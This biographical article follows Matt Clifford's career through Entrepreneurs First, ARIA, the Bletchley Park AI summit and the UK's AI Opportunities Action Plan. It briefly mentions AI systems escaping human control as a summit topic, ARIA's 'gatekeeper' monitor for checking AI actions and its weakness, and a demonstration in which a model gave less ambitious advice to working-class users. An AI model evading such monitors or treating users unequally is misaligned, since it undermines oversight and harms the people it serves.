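# Matt Clifford: entrepreneur, UK government AI adviser and Anthropic executive

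## Education, McKinsey and Entrepreneurs First, 2004 to 2022

Matt Clifford, born in 1985, is a British technology investor who became one of the main authors of the UK government's policy on artificial intelligence. He co-founded Entrepreneurs First (EF), an investment firm that backs individuals before they have a company. In 2023 he prepared the first international summit on the risks of AI for Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, and a year later he began writing a plan for AI in Britain for Sunak's Labour successor, Keir Starmer. He now works for Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. His main posts up to December 2026 are these:

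- 2009 to 2011: analyst at the consultancy McKinsey & Company in London.
- 2011 to December 2023: co-founder and chief executive of EF. He has chaired the firm since then, as a non-executive from April 2026.
- 2020: joined the board of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency.
- 2022 to November 2026: founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. He resigned on 6 September 2026, with a handover period to 6 November.
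- 2023: led the design of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which grew into the AI Safety Institute, then represented the prime minister in preparing the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- July 2024 to January 2025: author of the AI Opportunities Action Plan.
- January 2025 to summer 2025: Starmer's adviser on AI.
- September 2026 onwards: head of international affairs at Anthropic.

Clifford lists most of these posts on his website, and the science minister, McDonald (2026), gave the dates of the Anthropic announcement and the ARIA resignation in a letter to MPs. Many older biographies still call Clifford the chair of ARIA or the prime minister's adviser, but he no longer holds either post.

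### Cambridge, MIT and McKinsey

Clifford entered Clare College, Cambridge, in 2004. He became president of its student union and founded the group Clare Politics, according to Clare College's *Clare alumnus helps steer UK growth strategy*. On Mishcon de Reya's radio programme *Jazz Shaper* (2019), he described his first degree as medieval history, and the presenter reminded him that it was history and management.

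Clifford then took a master's in political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a Kennedy Scholarship, which sends British graduates to Harvard or MIT. Political science there turned out to be heavily quantitative. In Clare College's *Investing in talent*, he called the move from historian to applied statistician "a huge academic pivot" and said it convinced him that technology would be the main thing in his next couple of decades. He is now a trustee of the Kennedy Memorial Trust, the scholarship's charity, and its *Harnessing the power of AI* lists him under MIT 2008.

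He joined McKinsey's London office in 2009, where he met Alice Bentinck, another new consultant. Both left after two years. Clifford has consistently said he left because Britain's most ambitious graduates were going into banks, law firms and consultancies when they could have been building companies. He told Clare College that the work had taught him a lot but that he felt "several stages away from the action". He told Mishcon de Reya that almost every colleague he asked called the job a stepping stone to something else, and he began to wonder what would happen if nobody needed one.

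Teach First, which places strong graduates as teachers in struggling schools, was one model for Entrepreneurs First (EF). Clifford has also traced the idea to a McKinsey project on using university graduates to grow a technology cluster in east London. In *Interview with Matt Clifford* (2013), published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that corporate experience had helped him run EF, which was more of a "people product" than a technology one. He added that the founders lost some credibility among start-up people because of that experience and had to unlearn part of it. By his count, about a third of his McKinsey intake left to start companies, but he said that a training ground designed for founders wouldn't look like McKinsey.

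Clifford has said that starting EF was less brave than it sounds. He was 25 and had never worked in technology or investment, but he could go back to his old job if EF failed.

### How Entrepreneurs First works

Venture capital firms usually wait for a team to bring them an idea, then ask about the size of the market and the likely margins. Entrepreneurs First (EF) can't ask about either, because it chooses people before they have a company. In McKinsey's *Entrepreneur First CEO Matt Clifford on early stage talent investing*, Clifford argued that incubators, accelerators and venture funds treat the supply of founders as fixed. He thinks a firm can increase that supply by approaching people who would otherwise have done something else.

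EF starts by selecting individuals who have what Clifford calls "edge", a personal advantage that could plausibly support a big company six months later. It might be a deep understanding of a technology, such as machine learning, or close knowledge of an industry's problems from having worked in it. In the early years, EF's selectors also tested for stubbornness. In one exercise Clifford described to 80,000 Hours, candidates had to say how they would get 30 desks and 30 chairs for a free office in two weeks with almost no money. Whatever the candidate proposed, the interviewer said it had produced ten and asked about the other twenty. The interviewer then said the next idea had produced two. At least four people interviewed each candidate and marked separately, so that a charming applicant couldn't sway the whole group. Clifford admitted that he had no evidence yet that the desk question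 worked.

The people EF picks then spend about three months together, in groups of 50 to 100, on a stipend from the firm. Their first job is to find a co-founder among the others, most of whom they have never met. This breaks a well-known Silicon Valley rule against starting a company with a stranger. Clifford says he and Bentinck hadn't heard of the rule when they began.

Each new pair has to test an idea, mostly by talking to possible customers. Clifford says EF companies usually die because nobody wanted the product, and few die because the founders ran them badly. Kivo, one of the first year's successes, made presentation software for management consultants. Its founders had never been consultants, so they spent their time with the many consultants EF knew until they understood the problem.

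EF decides whether to invest only at that point. In return for the stipend, it gets the option to buy a stake in any company that emerges.

Under EF's 2026 terms, participants give up no shares for their living costs. If EF's investment committee approves a team, the firm offers up to $250,000. The first $125,000 buys 8% of the company through a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity", a contract that turns into shares when the company later sells shares at a set price. This values the whole company at about $1.56 million ($125,000 divided by 0.08). The other $125,000 is optional and sets no valuation of its own. Instead, EF gets the best terms the company gives any later investor of the same type. If the next such investor signs a SAFE valuing the company at $10 million, EF's second $125,000 converts into another 1.25%, for a total of 9.25% before the share sale dilutes everyone's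 holdings.

EF's stated purpose is to create companies that wouldn't have existed otherwise, but it is very hard to check whether it does. In 2013 Clifford complained to 80,000 Hours that start-up programmes only have data on the people they chose, not on what became of those they turned away. The same is true of EF. A valuable portfolio shows that the firm picked able people, and perhaps helped them, but some of them might have founded something anyway.

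### From non-profit to a $1.3 billion valuation

EF, then called Entrepreneur First, began as a non-profit. Its first group of 32 graduates founded 11 companies, worth a combined £22 million at their first funding round, according to 80,000 Hours. Companies and public bodies paid for it. The University of St Andrews' *School delivering for Code First Girls* (February 2014) named Microsoft, McKinsey, Experian, the City of London, BSkyB and Silicon Valley Bank as supporters. Clifford told Mishcon de Reya that EF took about three years to really work, and that nearly everyone he and Bentinck spoke to had thought it was a terrible idea.

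EF changed from a good cause to an investor in 2015, when it launched its first fund and began putting money into the companies itself. It opened in Singapore the next year. In 2017 Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, led a $12.4 million investment in EF and joined its board. ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* quotes Hoffman as saying that EF interested him because it recruited individuals at any point in their careers, which ordinary accelerators did not. EF opened in Berlin, Paris, Bangalore and Hong Kong in 2018, left Hong Kong in 2019, opened in Toronto in 2020, and closed in Toronto, Berlin and Singapore in 2023.

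EF raised $158 million in 2022 in a round that valued it at $560 million. The investors included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of the founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind, so prominent people in the industry already had money in Clifford's firm when he prepared a summit on AI the following year. His links to AI companies through EF later drew complaints of a conflict of interest.

In March 2026, with Bentinck now chief executive, EF raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.3 billion. Lewin (2026), in *Entrepreneurs First crowned a unicorn following $200m fundraise*, reported that $130 million of this went into the management company rather than the fund that backs start-ups. The $1.3 billion is therefore investors' valuation of EF as a business. The figure of more than $16 billion in EF's publicity is the combined value of all the companies that came through the programme, in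 which EF holds only a part.

That larger number is the firm's own, and the figures for earlier years don't fit together on any obvious method of counting. Mishcon de Reya gave $1.5 billion in 2019. Clifford told Clare College around 2022 that EF had built companies worth "over $10 billion", yet Entrepreneurs First (2026), in the press release for the latest round, put the portfolio at $3 billion in 2021, and Lewin gave the same value for the portfolio at the time of the 2022 round. The figures are also mostly paper valuations. Bentinck told Lewin that EF had not yet sold down any of its positions.

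Some of the returns have been real, though. Twitter paid $150 million for Magic Pony Technology, an EF company that was about a year old and had raised only a couple of million pounds. Other EF companies still operating include PolyAI, which makes voice agents, and Cleo, a financial app. Much of the portfolio uses machine learning, which EF backed deliberately. Clifford says it began investing seriously in the field in 2013, long before most politicians had reason to think about it.

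In 2013 Clifford thought London "totally viable" as a place to build a start-up, though still far behind Silicon Valley. Since 2024 EF has moved every company it funds to the San Francisco area, and all of them now incorporate in the United States. Lewin reported that around 60% of the founders are still European and that a similar share stay in America for good. Bentinck justifies the move by saying that American customers decide in hours or days and that the companies raise money faster. The move may well be right for the founders, but it fits less well with EF's original aim of changing what ambitious people in Britain did with their careers.

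### Code First Girls

Clifford and Bentinck started their other organisation in response to the shortage of women applying to EF. About 80% of applicants were men, as were more than 90% of those with a technical background. People in technology tended to call this a pipeline problem without trying to fix it. The two founders decided to run a coding course for women.

The founders announced Code First Girls in November 2012 and taught the first course in the summer of 2013. Sources disagree about when it began. IET's *Code First Girls teaches 200,000 women coding for free* gives 2012, while the Kennedy Memorial Trust and London Tech Week's *Matt Clifford CBE* give 2013. At the time, Creative Bloq's *Initiatives encourage women to code* announced a launch on 27 November, and KitGuru's *Women of tech given leg up* put the start of lessons in mid-2013, so the launch must have been in 2012.

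Clifford recalled that about 20 women took that course, in Canary Wharf in London. Tech Monitor reported when it ended that it had run for nine weeks and covered web development with HTML, CSS, Ruby and JavaScript. Bentinck credited the scheme with raising the share of women among EF's applicants from under 20% to more than 40%. The courses have since changed with the job market. University of Bath's *Code First Girls* describes eight-week classes in web development, Python and data, as well as four-week online courses.

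Code First Girls had taught 10,000 women by 2019. It announced in February 2023 that it had taught 100,000, and in June 2024 that it had reached 200,000, as Shiny Shiny reported in *Code First Girls reaches 200,000 coding milestone* (2024). As it grew, it changed from a social enterprise into a profit-making business, as its chief executive Anna Brailsford explained in TechRound's *Meet Anna Brailsford*.

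All these totals come from the organisation and should be treated with some caution. Code First Girls' *100K women taught to code* (2023) refers both to women taught and to "opportunities" to learn, so the count may include some women more than once. It also compares 44,861 such opportunities in 2022 with the 6,450 women who started computing degrees in Britain that year. A short beginners' course is not equivalent to a degree, so the comparison mostly shows how many women wanted to try coding.

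### The newsletter and the book

Clifford and Bentinck each received an MBE for services to business in 2016. In 2018 he started *Thoughts in Between*, a free weekly newsletter on how technology was changing politics and society, which he wrote until 2022. Its readers, who he said numbered in the thousands, included policymakers and politicians. The newsletter is the best record of his views on AI before he had any official role in it, and his main interest was power between states.

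In issue 19 of *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, Clifford recommended an essay on "AI nationalism" by Ian Hogarth, the investor who would later chair the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth argued that a country's capacity to build and use AI would determine how well it could compete, and Clifford highlighted the idea of "AI client states", countries with no strategic AI capability of their own. In issue 24, Clifford warned against "goodies vs. baddies" stories about Chinese AI, and pointed to a data privacy crackdown in Shandong Province that didn't fit the story of a unified Chinese threat to the West. The authorities there had brought criminal charges against 11 companies.

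In issue 17, Clifford sounded more like the founder of EF when he argued that skilled staff can govern a technology company even where shareholders have little control, because talent is what the company can least easily replace. He saw a sign of this at Google, which said it would stop its AI work for the US military after thousands of employees signed a petition against the work.

Bloomsbury published *How to Be a Founder*, which Clifford wrote with Bentinck, in 2022. The book turns EF's method into advice on working out your edge, finding a co-founder, and talking to customers before you trust your own idea. Clifford insists that founders are not a special type of person, and that most of the qualities of a good founder would also make a good executive. The difference, he told McKinsey, is that a founder has to get things done with almost no resources and no certainty about what the job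 is.

The same year, just after Clifford became chair of ARIA, Hoffman showed him ChatGPT, some months before its public release. Hoffman was then on the board of OpenAI. Clifford asked for a dialogue between God and the pope about what AI would mean for the Catholic church. ChatGPT immediately produced a coherent script, which astounded him, according to an Observer profile carried by Magzter.

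## ARIA and the Bletchley Park summit, 2022 to mid-2024

On 20 July 2022 the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, appointed Clifford founding chair of ARIA, the government's new funder of high-risk research. It was Clifford's first big public post, and it wasn't specifically about AI.

The government had earlier picked Peter Highnam, deputy director of the US defence research agency DARPA, as ARIA's chief executive. Saxton Bampfylde's advert for Clifford's job, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) Chair*, still listed Highnam as chief executive. Kwarteng instead appointed Ilan Gur, a founding programme director at the American energy research agency ARPA-E. Gur would set the agency's agenda and direct its funding, while Clifford would be the "steward for ARIA's effective governance", according to Saxton Bampfylde's appointment notice, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*.

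### What ARIA funds and what its chair decides

Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, had pushed for a British DARPA. Parliament legislated for one in the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, and ARIA formally came into being in January 2023 with £800 million in funding, according to Physics World's *UK creates ‘high-risk, high reward’ research funding agency*. The government has since promised at least £1 billion for 2025 to 2029. ARIA's budget for 2024-25 was £276 million. On his website, Clifford calls it a £1.4 billion agency but doesn't say what period the figure covers.

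ARIA has unusual freedom for a public body. It doesn't have to answer freedom of information requests, although its sponsoring department can release whatever it holds about the agency. The business department briefly sponsored ARIA, and the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over in February 2023. Under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), ministers have no say over which programmes ARIA runs, and people with relevant technical expertise decide which projects get money. ARIA must still publish the names of those it funds, except where national security is at stake.

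Programme directors choose most of what ARIA funds. In its policy statement for the agency, the UK government said it expected to hire them for three to five years, each to lead one research programme worth many millions of pounds. A director starts with what ARIA calls an "opportunity space", an important area that other funders have neglected, and builds a programme within it. Grants of up to £500,000 let small teams test ideas that might grow into something larger. ARIA takes no shares in the resulting companies and keeps no intellectual property, according to ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?*. Eight directors started in October 2023 and another eight in April 2025.

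The chair sets the board's priorities, speaks for it to the secretary of state and ensures that the agency has a robust policy on conflicts of interest, but he doesn't pick grants. The chief executive runs ARIA day to day and answers to Parliament for its spending. The chair's greatest power is over appointments. Ministers chose the first chief executive, but after that the chair appoints the chief executive and the other executive board members, after consulting the non-executives. It was therefore Clifford's job to appoint Gur's successor, Kathleen Fisher, who took over in February 2026. Those appointments and the board's oversight are a better measure of his record at ARIA than any particular project.

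ARIA's projects include hardier potatoes, brain implants and small outdoor experiments in cooling the climate, which some scientists fear could disrupt rainfall. The programme closest to Clifford's later work is Safeguarded AI, which grew out of an opportunity space called Mathematics for Safe AI and received £59 million from ARIA. Its researchers set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks what another AI system proposes to do. The gatekeeper would use a mathematical model of the setting, such as an electricity grid, and approve an action only with a proof that the risk stays below an agreed limit. This could give much firmer assurance than testing, which can only sample what a system might do. But the proof applies only to the model, so a gatekeeper with a poor model of the grid could approve something dangerous.

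ARIA has also drawn criticism for funding American companies. In 2026 the news site Democracy for Sale found that about an eighth of the agency's research funding over two years had gone to American technology firms and venture capital groups. The Guardian put the sums at £23 million for nine technology companies and £29.4 million for three venture capital groups. The economist Cecilia Rikap accused ARIA of using taxpayers' money to strengthen the American technology industry. Some of the best researchers may well be abroad, but ARIA takes no stake in what it funds, so the British public gets a return only if the work, jobs or know-how end up in Britain. That is less certain when the recipient is American.

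### The Frontier AI Taskforce

By early 2023 Clifford had a government post and knew the heads of the leading AI companies. He thought he could bridge the gap between government and the companies, according to TIME. That spring he led the design of a government team to study the most capable AI models. The team was based on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, whose former head, Kate Bingham, had recently joined ARIA's board. The government first called it the Foundation Model Taskforce and later the Frontier AI Taskforce.

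Ian Hogarth, whose essay on "AI nationalism" Clifford had recommended to his newsletter's readers, chaired the Taskforce. In June the three leading AI laboratories agreed to give the team access to their models. Clifford became vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, where he was to connect its work to the coming summit, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament. The other members included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

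In November 2023 the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. It had £100 million for that financial year and the next, with a promise of similar funding to the end of the decade. The United States, Singapore and Japan soon set up their own institutes. Clifford was still vice-chair of the British institute's advisory board in September 2024. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

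### "Not zero"

On 5 June 2023, while he was advising on the Taskforce, Clifford gave the TalkTV interview that made him known outside the technology industry. A week earlier, AI scientists and executives had signed a letter comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) gives the fullest account of the interview.

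Clifford said the near-term risks were "pretty scary", because people could already use AI to devise biological weapons or launch large cyber-attacks. Within two years, he expected models that could make such threats bad enough to "kill many humans – not all humans". Asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said, "I think it is not zero." He also said that nobody yet knew how to control these models, and that regulation had to be global as well as national. But he thought AI might also cure diseases and help the economy reach carbon neutrality.

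Clifford said that headlines claiming AI could kill many humans within two years did not reflect his views, according to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns*. He wrote on Twitter that short- and long-term risks were both real but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here".

His complaint was only partly fair. The words about killing many humans and the two-year period were his own, but the headlines left out that he was describing what people might do with AI as a weapon. He had treated machines more intelligent than humans as a separate danger and placed a two-year timescale for them at the "bullish end of the spectrum". Some coverage was plainly wrong, though. Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years, warns Sunak adviser* gave his estimate of the chance of extinction as "zero".

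The next day Paul Scully, the minister for technology, warned against talking only about a "Terminator-style scenario" and missing the good that AI was already doing, as reported in The Independent's *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser*.

Clifford had become more cautious by the autumn. In June he had said that people could use AI "today" to create new recipes for biological weapons. In November he told MPs that the risk from current models was relatively low, and that it was an open question whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack from start to finish.

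### Preparing for Bletchley Park

In August 2023 Sunak's government chose Clifford and Jonathan Black to prepare an international summit on AI safety, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023). Silicon UK's *UK Appoints Tech Expert, Diplomat To Head AI Safety Summit* noted that Black had been a deputy national security adviser and Britain's "sherpa" for the G7 and G20, the official who negotiates on a leader's behalf before a summit. Clifford, who came from business, took a sabbatical from EF.

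They had less than three months to prepare the summit. The law firm Akin Gump's briefing, *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), listed what was still unsettled on the day they were appointed: the date, the guest list, who in government was in charge, what the summit should produce, and whether China could attend.

Clifford writes on his website that he led the preparations and negotiations. He shared that job with Black, and public accounts rarely separate their work. Sunak decided to hold the summit. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, launched the formal talks with other countries and organisations in September, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). DSIT's civil servants supported the negotiations, and Hogarth's Taskforce prepared the demonstrations that opened the discussions. Clifford and Black negotiated before the summit, and Clifford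 said they spoke to the White House and the US Department of Commerce weekly, then daily.

The best account of that work is Clifford's evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023, six days after the summit, recorded in *Oral evidence* (2023). He appeared with Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official responsible for digital technology. Clifford said that in the summer the team would probably have settled for getting AI safety onto the international agenda.

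Clifford told MPs the reason for the hurry was that more money reliably produced more capable models, but even their developers could not predict what a new model would be able to do. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. He expected the models of 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times that investment, or $600 million to $6 billion.

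Clifford told the committee that the organisers used "safety" to mean two things. The first was what powerful systems could do and who could get hold of them, and the second was whether the systems acted as their users intended. The roundtables covered deliberate misuse, the possibility of AI systems escaping human control, and the effects of building AI into everyday life, including bias and interference in elections.

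### What the summit agreed

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The European Union also signed, so TIME counts 29 signatories. Clifford told MPs that the declaration was the first shared statement of what frontier AI is, what its risks are and how countries might work together on them. He admitted that the negotiators had kept it fairly general to get everyone's agreement, and that it placed no formal obligations on anyone.

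China's part in the summit caused some confusion at the time. China took a full part in the first day, which was open to every country. The second day had two meetings. Donelan chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, which China also joined. Sunak chaired the other, on testing AI models, only for what Clifford called "like-minded" countries: the G7, Singapore, South Korea and Australia.

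Reports suggested China had refused to sign up to testing. Clifford, who had worked with the Chinese government over the summer, said there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had never planned to have China in that meeting. He said Chinese AI companies had no customers in the West and Western ones had none in China, and that close security testing needed a level of trust the two sides didn't have. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP who supported inviting China, pointed out that the separation between the markets might not last. Clifford hoped the two sides' standards would become more alike, but doubted that China would ever join the same testing regime.

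The ministers' meeting produced a plan for a report on the state of the science, which Clifford cautiously compared to the work of the UN's climate panel. Bengio would chair it, with experts nominated by each country, and it would be ready for the next summit, in South Korea six months later. A third summit would follow in France. Clifford called the six-month gap "a bit of a coup", since yearly meetings would have fallen too far behind the technology.

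The most important result for Britain was an agreement in which nine companies said they would work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The organisers added Mistral, a French company that releases its models openly, and Elon Musk's AI company.

Clifford thought governments had to be involved in testing because private companies didn't know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them. He also thought competition put pressure on companies to test for less time. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and Clifford doubted that it would feel able to wait as long again.

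He wanted governments to test each model in the form the public would get. Testers could use a chatbot if that was the only way people would use the model, but they would need the whole model if the developer planned to release it for anyone to alter. The British team also had access without logging, so that its questions could not end up in the training of a later model.

Clifford called the agreement "landmark", but he told the Labour MP Dawn Butler that it was not a law and that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Britain was relying on the good faith of companies whose commercial incentives, by his own account, made outside testing necessary.

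He said the summit had left three questions open. Countries disagreed about whether releasing models openly benefited the public or irreversibly spread dangerous tools, and about how broadly to define safety. They also hadn't settled what poorer countries should do if a few companies in America, Britain and China built all the most powerful systems.

### Extreme risks and present harms

The most common complaint about the summit was that it focused more on possible catastrophes than on harms that had already happened. Butler told the committee that some civil society groups felt left out. A later ITPro profile, drawing on the Financial Times, reported criticism that Clifford had too much influence for an unelected adviser and that his interest in existential threats came at the expense of bias, inaccuracy and copyright.

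Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked Clifford whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," he answered, and he said the same of misinformation and electoral interference. He added that most of these problems were older than AI, but that AI could make them so much larger that they became different in kind. He rejected the split between short-term and long-term risks because, with new models due in 2024, he thought of them all as short-term.

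He also denied that the summit had excluded the subject. One of its opening demonstrations showed a model giving less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. He said it was "semantics" whether to call that a safety problem, but most people in the room thought it needed to be addressed in the next generation of models.

That is a good answer to the charge that the organisers ignored present harms, but a weaker answer to the charge that they treated those harms as secondary. Clifford himself told MPs that the summit had focused on catastrophic risk. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, a government question-and-answer piece from that same week, he gave the two biggest risks as misuse and loss of control, and did not include bias.

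The MPs' sharper questions were about regulation. Clark pointed out that the White House was consulting on a draft memorandum with detailed requirements for American agencies' use of AI in areas such as policing and tenant screening. Britain was leaving such matters to existing regulators and had no AI bill planned. Mian had to defend that policy, and Clifford broadly agreed with it. He thought that, apart from the most powerful general-purpose models, AI mostly made familiar problems bigger, and that regulators were more likely to need skills and staff than new powers. Clark replied that it was worth checking whether regulators had the powers they needed rather than assuming they did.

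Clifford wanted the heaviest scrutiny to fall on the few companies building the largest models, leaving small firms free to build products on those models. He disagreed with commentators who called the government's approach regulatory capture (rules shaped to suit the industry), because the biggest companies were the ones that had to open their models to testing. The argument is reasonable, but it also suited his own business, since EF made its money from the kind of start-ups he wanted to leave alone, many of them in AI.

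He ended his evidence by telling MPs to prepare for machines that match people across every kind of task. He did not expect them in the next year or two, but said very intelligent people in the field thought them "totally possible" within the decade. It didn't matter much to him whether such machines would be conscious, because someone killed by a killer robot would not care whether it was sentient.

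### After the summit

Clifford's government job ended that Friday, 10 November. When Butler asked why he wasn't going to work for the AI Safety Institute, he said he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". Straight after the hearing he caught the Eurostar to brief the French team.

He returned to his old job only briefly, handing the post of EF chief executive to Bentinck in early December so that he could work full-time on AI within the firm. In a post quoted in UKTN's *Matt Clifford steps down as Entrepreneur First CEO to focus on AI*, he called AI "the great opportunity and the great challenge of our time" and said the summit had made him surer of it. He expected the most talented people of the next generation to want to work on making powerful AI safe, and he wanted to find and fund the founders among them.

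In 2024 he ran an Entrepreneur First programme for founders called def/acc, short for "defensive acceleration". It aimed to speed up technologies that protect people, such as better cyber-security, so that defences keep pace with more powerful AI. The programme let Clifford treat safety as a business opportunity as well as a reason for governments to test companies' products.

He received a CBE for services to AI the same year. In September 2024 TIME put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. He told the magazine that governments had long had protocols for talking to each other, but "until last year they didn't have that for OpenAI and Anthropic". By then he was working for Labour on a plan to use AI for economic growth.

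## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and Downing Street, July 2024 to July 2025

Labour won the general election in July 2024 and hired Clifford within three weeks. On 26 July Peter Kyle, the new science secretary, announced that Clifford would write an AI Opportunities Action Plan on how AI could speed up economic growth and improve public services. DSIT's announcement, *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could eventually raise British productivity by up to 1.5% a year.

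DSIT's terms of reference, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), set Clifford four questions: how Britain could build a globally competitive AI industry, how it could use AI to raise productivity, how the government could use AI to serve citizens better, and what had to improve first in areas such as data, infrastructure, procurement and regulation. None was about safety, although Clifford had spent three months of 2023 preparing a summit on AI risks.

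He reported to Kyle, and DSIT's officials helped him write the Plan and look for conflicts of interest. His formal appointment as lead reviewer lasted six weeks, from 22 July to 3 September, but the government didn't publish the Plan until 13 January 2025. Its footnotes list sources accessed as late as 3 December, so somebody was still working on the text three months after the appointment ended.

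### "An AI maker, not an AI taker"

In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Clifford argued that investing too little in AI was much riskier than investing too much. He thought experts, on balance, expected AI to keep improving quickly, but that nobody could be sure. If progress slowed, Britain would still gain from the AI it already had, better infrastructure and more skilled people. If progress continued and Britain had not invested, other countries would make the important decisions about the technology.

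That reasoning is strongest for things that are useful either way, such as public supercomputers or regulators who understand AI. It is weaker for investment in individual companies, because a national champion that fails may leave little behind.

The first of the Plan's three parts covers the foundations: computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. The second is about getting AI into use, above all in the public sector. Clifford wanted departments to look for promising tools, test them quickly and spread the ones that worked. He also wanted the state to become a better customer for small firms, for example by paying start-ups for each tender round they got through.

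In the third part he called for British companies at the frontier of AI. He wrote that the market alone would not pay for a new challenger to the leading laboratories. Although he was a venture capitalist, he wanted something closer to Japan's trade ministry or Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s than to the "invisible hand".

Some of the Plan's numbers have thin support. Its claim that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 comes from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in Britain. Its claim that AI assistants save employees up to 20% of their time is based on interviews with business leaders.

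### The government's answer

Starmer endorsed the Plan on the day it came out and promised to "mainline AI into the veins" of the economy. The technology industry largely welcomed it. ITPro's *Public sector improvements, infrastructure investment, and AI pothole repairs* noted that the new policy was less cautious than the previous government's.

In its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the UK government wrote "agree" beside 47 of the 50 recommendations, though news reports said that ministers had accepted all of them. It "partially" agreed to a data set of British media for training AI and to new visa routes for graduates of top foreign universities. On copyright, it said only that it had launched a consultation. "Agree" could also mean very little, since DSIT answered each of six recommendations on public data by saying it would "explore" how to take them forward.

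A year later, ministers said in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report that they had met 38 of the 50 recommendations. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded this "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. Li, in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, objected that the government was measuring activity. The objection is fair, because a department can publish a strategy or designate a site and count the action as done well before anyone benefits. The use of AI to help read a third of the NHS's chest X-rays is a more solid result.

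### Computing power, land and data

Clifford asked the government in recommendation 2 to expand the AI Research Resource, a network of public supercomputers for researchers and small companies, at least twentyfold by 2030. He expected each pound spent on AI chips to buy eight times as much computing power by then, so a twentyfold expansion would need only about two and a half times the spending on chips. He also wanted programme directors, modelled on those at DARPA and ARIA, to give large amounts of computing time to a few important projects, because spreading it thinly would achieve little.

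The government switched on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, in July 2025 and committed £2 billion to the expansion. According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) infographic, capacity rose from 2 exaflops in 2024 to 21 in 2025 (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). The target for 2030 is 420 exaflops, twenty times the 2025 figure.

Most of the computing power Britain needs would be privately owned. To get it built faster, Clifford used recommendation 4 to propose AI Growth Zones, where companies building data centres would get quicker planning decisions and better access to electricity. He suggested former industrial towns and coastal Scotland, which already have energy capacity, and Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Ministers chose Culham as the first zone and had designated five by January 2026.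 They credited the zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. But they said the next task was to take the zones "from designation to delivery", so those totals are better read as commitments than as finished data centres.

Recommendations 7 to 13 concern the National Data Library, which Labour had already planned as a way to open public data to researchers and companies. Clifford wanted it to release at least five valuable data sets quickly. He also thought the government should decide what new data to collect, as UK Biobank had done for medical research, and use synthetic data in place of highly sensitive records. The library received over £100 million in the 2025 spending review. By January 2026 it had published guidance on preparing government data for AI and launched its first call for proposals, but ministers said only that they had "begun" to open the most important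 data sets.

### Safety and regulation

Clifford kept safety in the Plan, but he presented good regulation and testing mainly as ways to make people trust AI enough to use it. In recommendation 23 he asked the government to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute, which he had helped to set up, and to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier AI. He wrote that any new rules should preserve the trust and collaboration the institute had built. He did not say in the Plan whether testing should become compulsory, although he had told MPs in 2023 that companies could withdraw from their voluntary testing agreement.

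For everyone else, he wanted existing regulators to have more money and expertise, run supervised trials of new products and report every year on how they had helped AI innovation. This was close to what he had told MPs, but recommendation 28 added a fallback that went well beyond giving regulators more staff. If regulators still held companies back, the government could consider a central body with legal powers to license trials that overrode the rules of a particular sector. The body would take on liability for the risks. Clifford suggested testing the idea on a small scale first.

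The government said it would consult on a law covering the most powerful models and put the institute on a statutory footing. Work on the law soon appeared to have stalled, according to the law firm BCLP. The January 2026 progress report listed £240 million for the institute, which had by then tested 30 frontier models, but it listed no such law. The government therefore followed Clifford's advice on testing without providing the legal clarity he had called essential.

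### The Sovereign AI Fund

Recommendation 50, the last and most ambitious, was for a new unit called UK Sovereign AI. It would invest in AI companies, find them computing power, give them access to public data and help them hire from abroad. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how companies governed frontier AI. Kyle told Parliament that the team would have the agility of the Vaccine Taskforce.

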